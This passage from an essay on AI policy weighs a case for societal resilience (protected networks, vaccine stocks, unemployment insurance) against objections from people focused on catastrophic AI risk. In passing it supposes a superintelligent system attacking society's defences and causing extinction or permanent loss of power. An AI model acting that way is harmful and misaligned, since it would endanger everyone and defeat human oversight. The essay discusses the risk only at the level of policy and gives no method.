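They apply the same thinking to danger. They expect very capable models to be widely available whatever the leading companies do, so they want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They argue that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include well-protected computer networks, vaccine stocks, and unemployment insurance that can cope with a sudden wave of layoffs. Most of these would be useful even if AI turned out to be less powerful than expected.

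People who put catastrophe first have a strong objection, which is that resilience means recovering, and nobody recovers from extinction or a permanent loss of power. Resilience would reduce the damage from Amodei's botnet, but a superintelligent system could also attack the defences. Reforming institutions also takes years, and Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, oliviahelens writes that the urgency of governance and alignment "cannot be overstated".

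Acemoglu could object that resilience helps people cope with whatever the companies build, whereas he wants to change what they build. A translator may also find little comfort in Kapoor and colleagues' complaint that some people make preserving the status quo "a goal unto itself". Cochrane would probably like their impatience with slow trials and ask what market failure justifies the rest of their proposals.

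The case for resilience is strongest for disasters that people could survive, which include most of the recorded harms from AI, and weakest for the disaster that Hubinger and Coxon fear most. Kapoor and colleagues keep alignment among their defences, but they also want resilience to become "central". If budgets do not grow, some of the money for resilience may have to come from research on keeping AI under control.
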